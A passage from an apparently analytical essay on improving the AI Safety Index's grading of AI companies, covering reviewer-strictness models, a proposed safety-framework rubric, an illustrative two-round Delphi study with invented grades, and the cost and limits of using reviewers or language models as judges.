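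Separate cut-offs are useful because reviewers can differ in how they use the scale as well as in how strict they are. In *FUSE* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 100 model outputs. They agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 for one half of the material and 0.85 for the other. Yet one expert was consistently stricter, scored only in steps of five and never used the top of the scale for the harmful responses. Adding a few points to each of that expert's scores wouldn't remove all these differences.

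The AI Safety Index doesn't have enough data for the full model. Seven reviewers grading nine companies produce at most 63 grades in a domain. A scale with 13 letter grades has 12 cut-offs per reviewer, or 84 in total, so the model would have to estimate more cut-offs than there are grades. V-Dem has a similar problem with experts who rate few cases, and handles it by assuming that experts' cut-offs resemble one another. The institute could do the same, or use a simpler model with one number for each reviewer's strictness.

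Even the simple model would do little to improve the ranking, since general strictness hardly affects the gaps between companies. It would help more with comparing domains, since reviewers who grade several domains link the strict and lenient groups.

It also treats strictness as an error, even when a reviewer is strict on purpose because they think AI companies should meet the standards of a nuclear power station. Subtracting that strictness would remove the opinion the reviewer meant to express, so the institute should publish the unadjusted grades next to any adjusted ones. Neither tool can show that the whole panel is too strict, because both compare reviewers only with one another.

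### A rubric that nobody seems to have used

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed combining letter grades with a structured method. Their rubric for safety frameworks has seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. Assessors grade each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

The criteria cover three questions: whether the framework would keep risks low if the company followed it (credibility and robustness), whether the company can and will follow it (feasibility, compliance and empowerment), and whether outsiders could tell (transparency and external scrutiny).

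Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested three ways to apply the rubric:

- A survey, in which experts grade the frameworks once. This is the cheapest and the closest to what the AI Safety Index does now.
- A Delphi study, in which experts see one another's reasons and grade again. This could catch misreadings, but the experts would still have only public evidence.
- An audit, in which assessors examine the company itself. This could show whether the company does what its framework promises, but the company would have to let them in.

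Nobody seems to have published an application of the rubric since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) describes it as one of two sets of criteria that had been proposed but not applied, and presents SaferAI's ratings as filling the gap. (This version of the paper also gives the corrected figure of 54% for a company that adopted every peer's best practice.) But SaferAI used its own criteria and staff, so nobody has tested the rubric or the Delphi method on safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework that scores high on their criteria would also do well on the rubric. A panel could check this by using the rubric to grade three or four frameworks that SaferAI has already scored.

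### Seven reviewers and two rounds

Here is how a small Delphi study could work for one company in the index's Risk Assessment domain. All the grades and reasons are invented.

| Reviewer | First grade | Reason | Second grade | Reason for changing or staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B+ | The tests cover every major risk | B | Accepts that the cyber tests are thin |
| 2 | B | Testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities | B | No new information |
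| 3 | B- | Good biology tests, thin cyber tests | B- | No new information |
| 4 | C+ | No trial of whether the model helps people cause harm | C+ | No new information |
| 5 | C | The results are hard to check | C+ | None given |
| 6 | D | Nobody outside the company tested the model | C+ | Had missed two outside tests on the sheet |
| 7 | D | Nobody independent reviewed the company's own tests | D | Testing a model is different from reviewing its developer's tests |

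The reviewers grade privately, and staff then send them all seven grades and reasons in random order, without names. Reviewers have a few days to grade again. The institute could then publish this:

| | Median | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | C+ | D to B+ | 2.19 (C) |
| Second round | C+ | D to B | 2.37 (C+) |

Reviewer 6's change is the most valuable because it corrected a mistaken D, which under the present system would have helped lower the company's letter grade from a C+ to a C. The median was a C+ both before and after the change, since it doesn't depend on how low the lowest grades are.

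Reviewer 7 is right that outside testing isn't the same as an independent review of the company's tests. The institute could settle this by defining "external review" in its grading scale, as an IDEA facilitator would clarify an ambiguous question. If Reviewer 7 still gives a D under that definition, the disagreement is about standards, and readers should see it.

Reviewer 5's change is the suspicious one because the reviewer moved towards the middle without giving a reason. That could be conformity, or the reviewer may always have been torn between a C and a C+. One unexplained change doesn't matter much, but if half the changes in an edition were unexplained, the second round would be increasing agreement without adding information, and the institute should drop it.

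A median and a range still don't show whether the D came from one reviewer or three. The IDEA guide recommends publishing everyone's final answers, and an unlabelled list of seven letter grades would take up hardly any more space. This is especially important when a panel is divided, because one reviewer can then change the median sharply. If four reviewers give a B+ and three give a D, the median is a B+. If one of the four switches to a D, the median falls to a D, while the average falls only from 2.31 to 1.99.

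### The cost in reviewers' time

A reviewer who grades nine companies in all six domains gives 54 grades, and the 2025 panels had at most 15 days. The IDEA guide allows two to six weeks for no more than 20 to 30 questions, so a second round for every grade would be a lot to ask of volunteers.

Researchers who use IDEA to model AI risks have also found that it takes a lot of time. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malware with help from an AI model that could solve increasingly difficult security tasks. Those estimates covered only one step in one kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers whole attacks, and a single ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert,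 each with a range and reasons. The two rounds took weeks or months. The related *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) saves some time by not requiring experts to reach consensus or change their first estimates.

The obvious way to shorten a second round is to repeat only the grades on which reviewers disagree. If first-round grades were more than a full letter apart in a third of cases, the second round would have 18 grades, which is within the guide's limit. The institute should also include a few cases in which everyone agreed, because a mistake on the grading sheet can lead all the reviewers to the same wrong grade. If one reviewer had noticed the survey answer misplaced under Alibaba Cloud, a second round would have given that reviewer a chance to tell the others.

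Some reviewers would also drop out. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants didn't finish the second round, and 21% of the experts in the AI Delphi study didn't complete all three rounds. At those rates a panel of seven would lose one or two people, enough to move a median. The guide excludes anyone who leaves after the first round. On such a small panel it may be better to keep their first grades, as long as the institute decides this before it sees the grades.

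Language models could replace some of the experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores this for risk estimates, and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. The AI judge in *FUSE* similarly ranked the material much as the three experts did, but its scores were about 24 points higher on one half and 18 on the other. An error of that size matters for an index that gives absolute grades. The best models also come from companies that the index grades, which is a worse conflict of interest than any the human reviewers have disclosed.

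It would be safer to let a language model help with the paperwork. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise the experts' comments between rounds, and also gave the experts the original comments so they could check the summaries.
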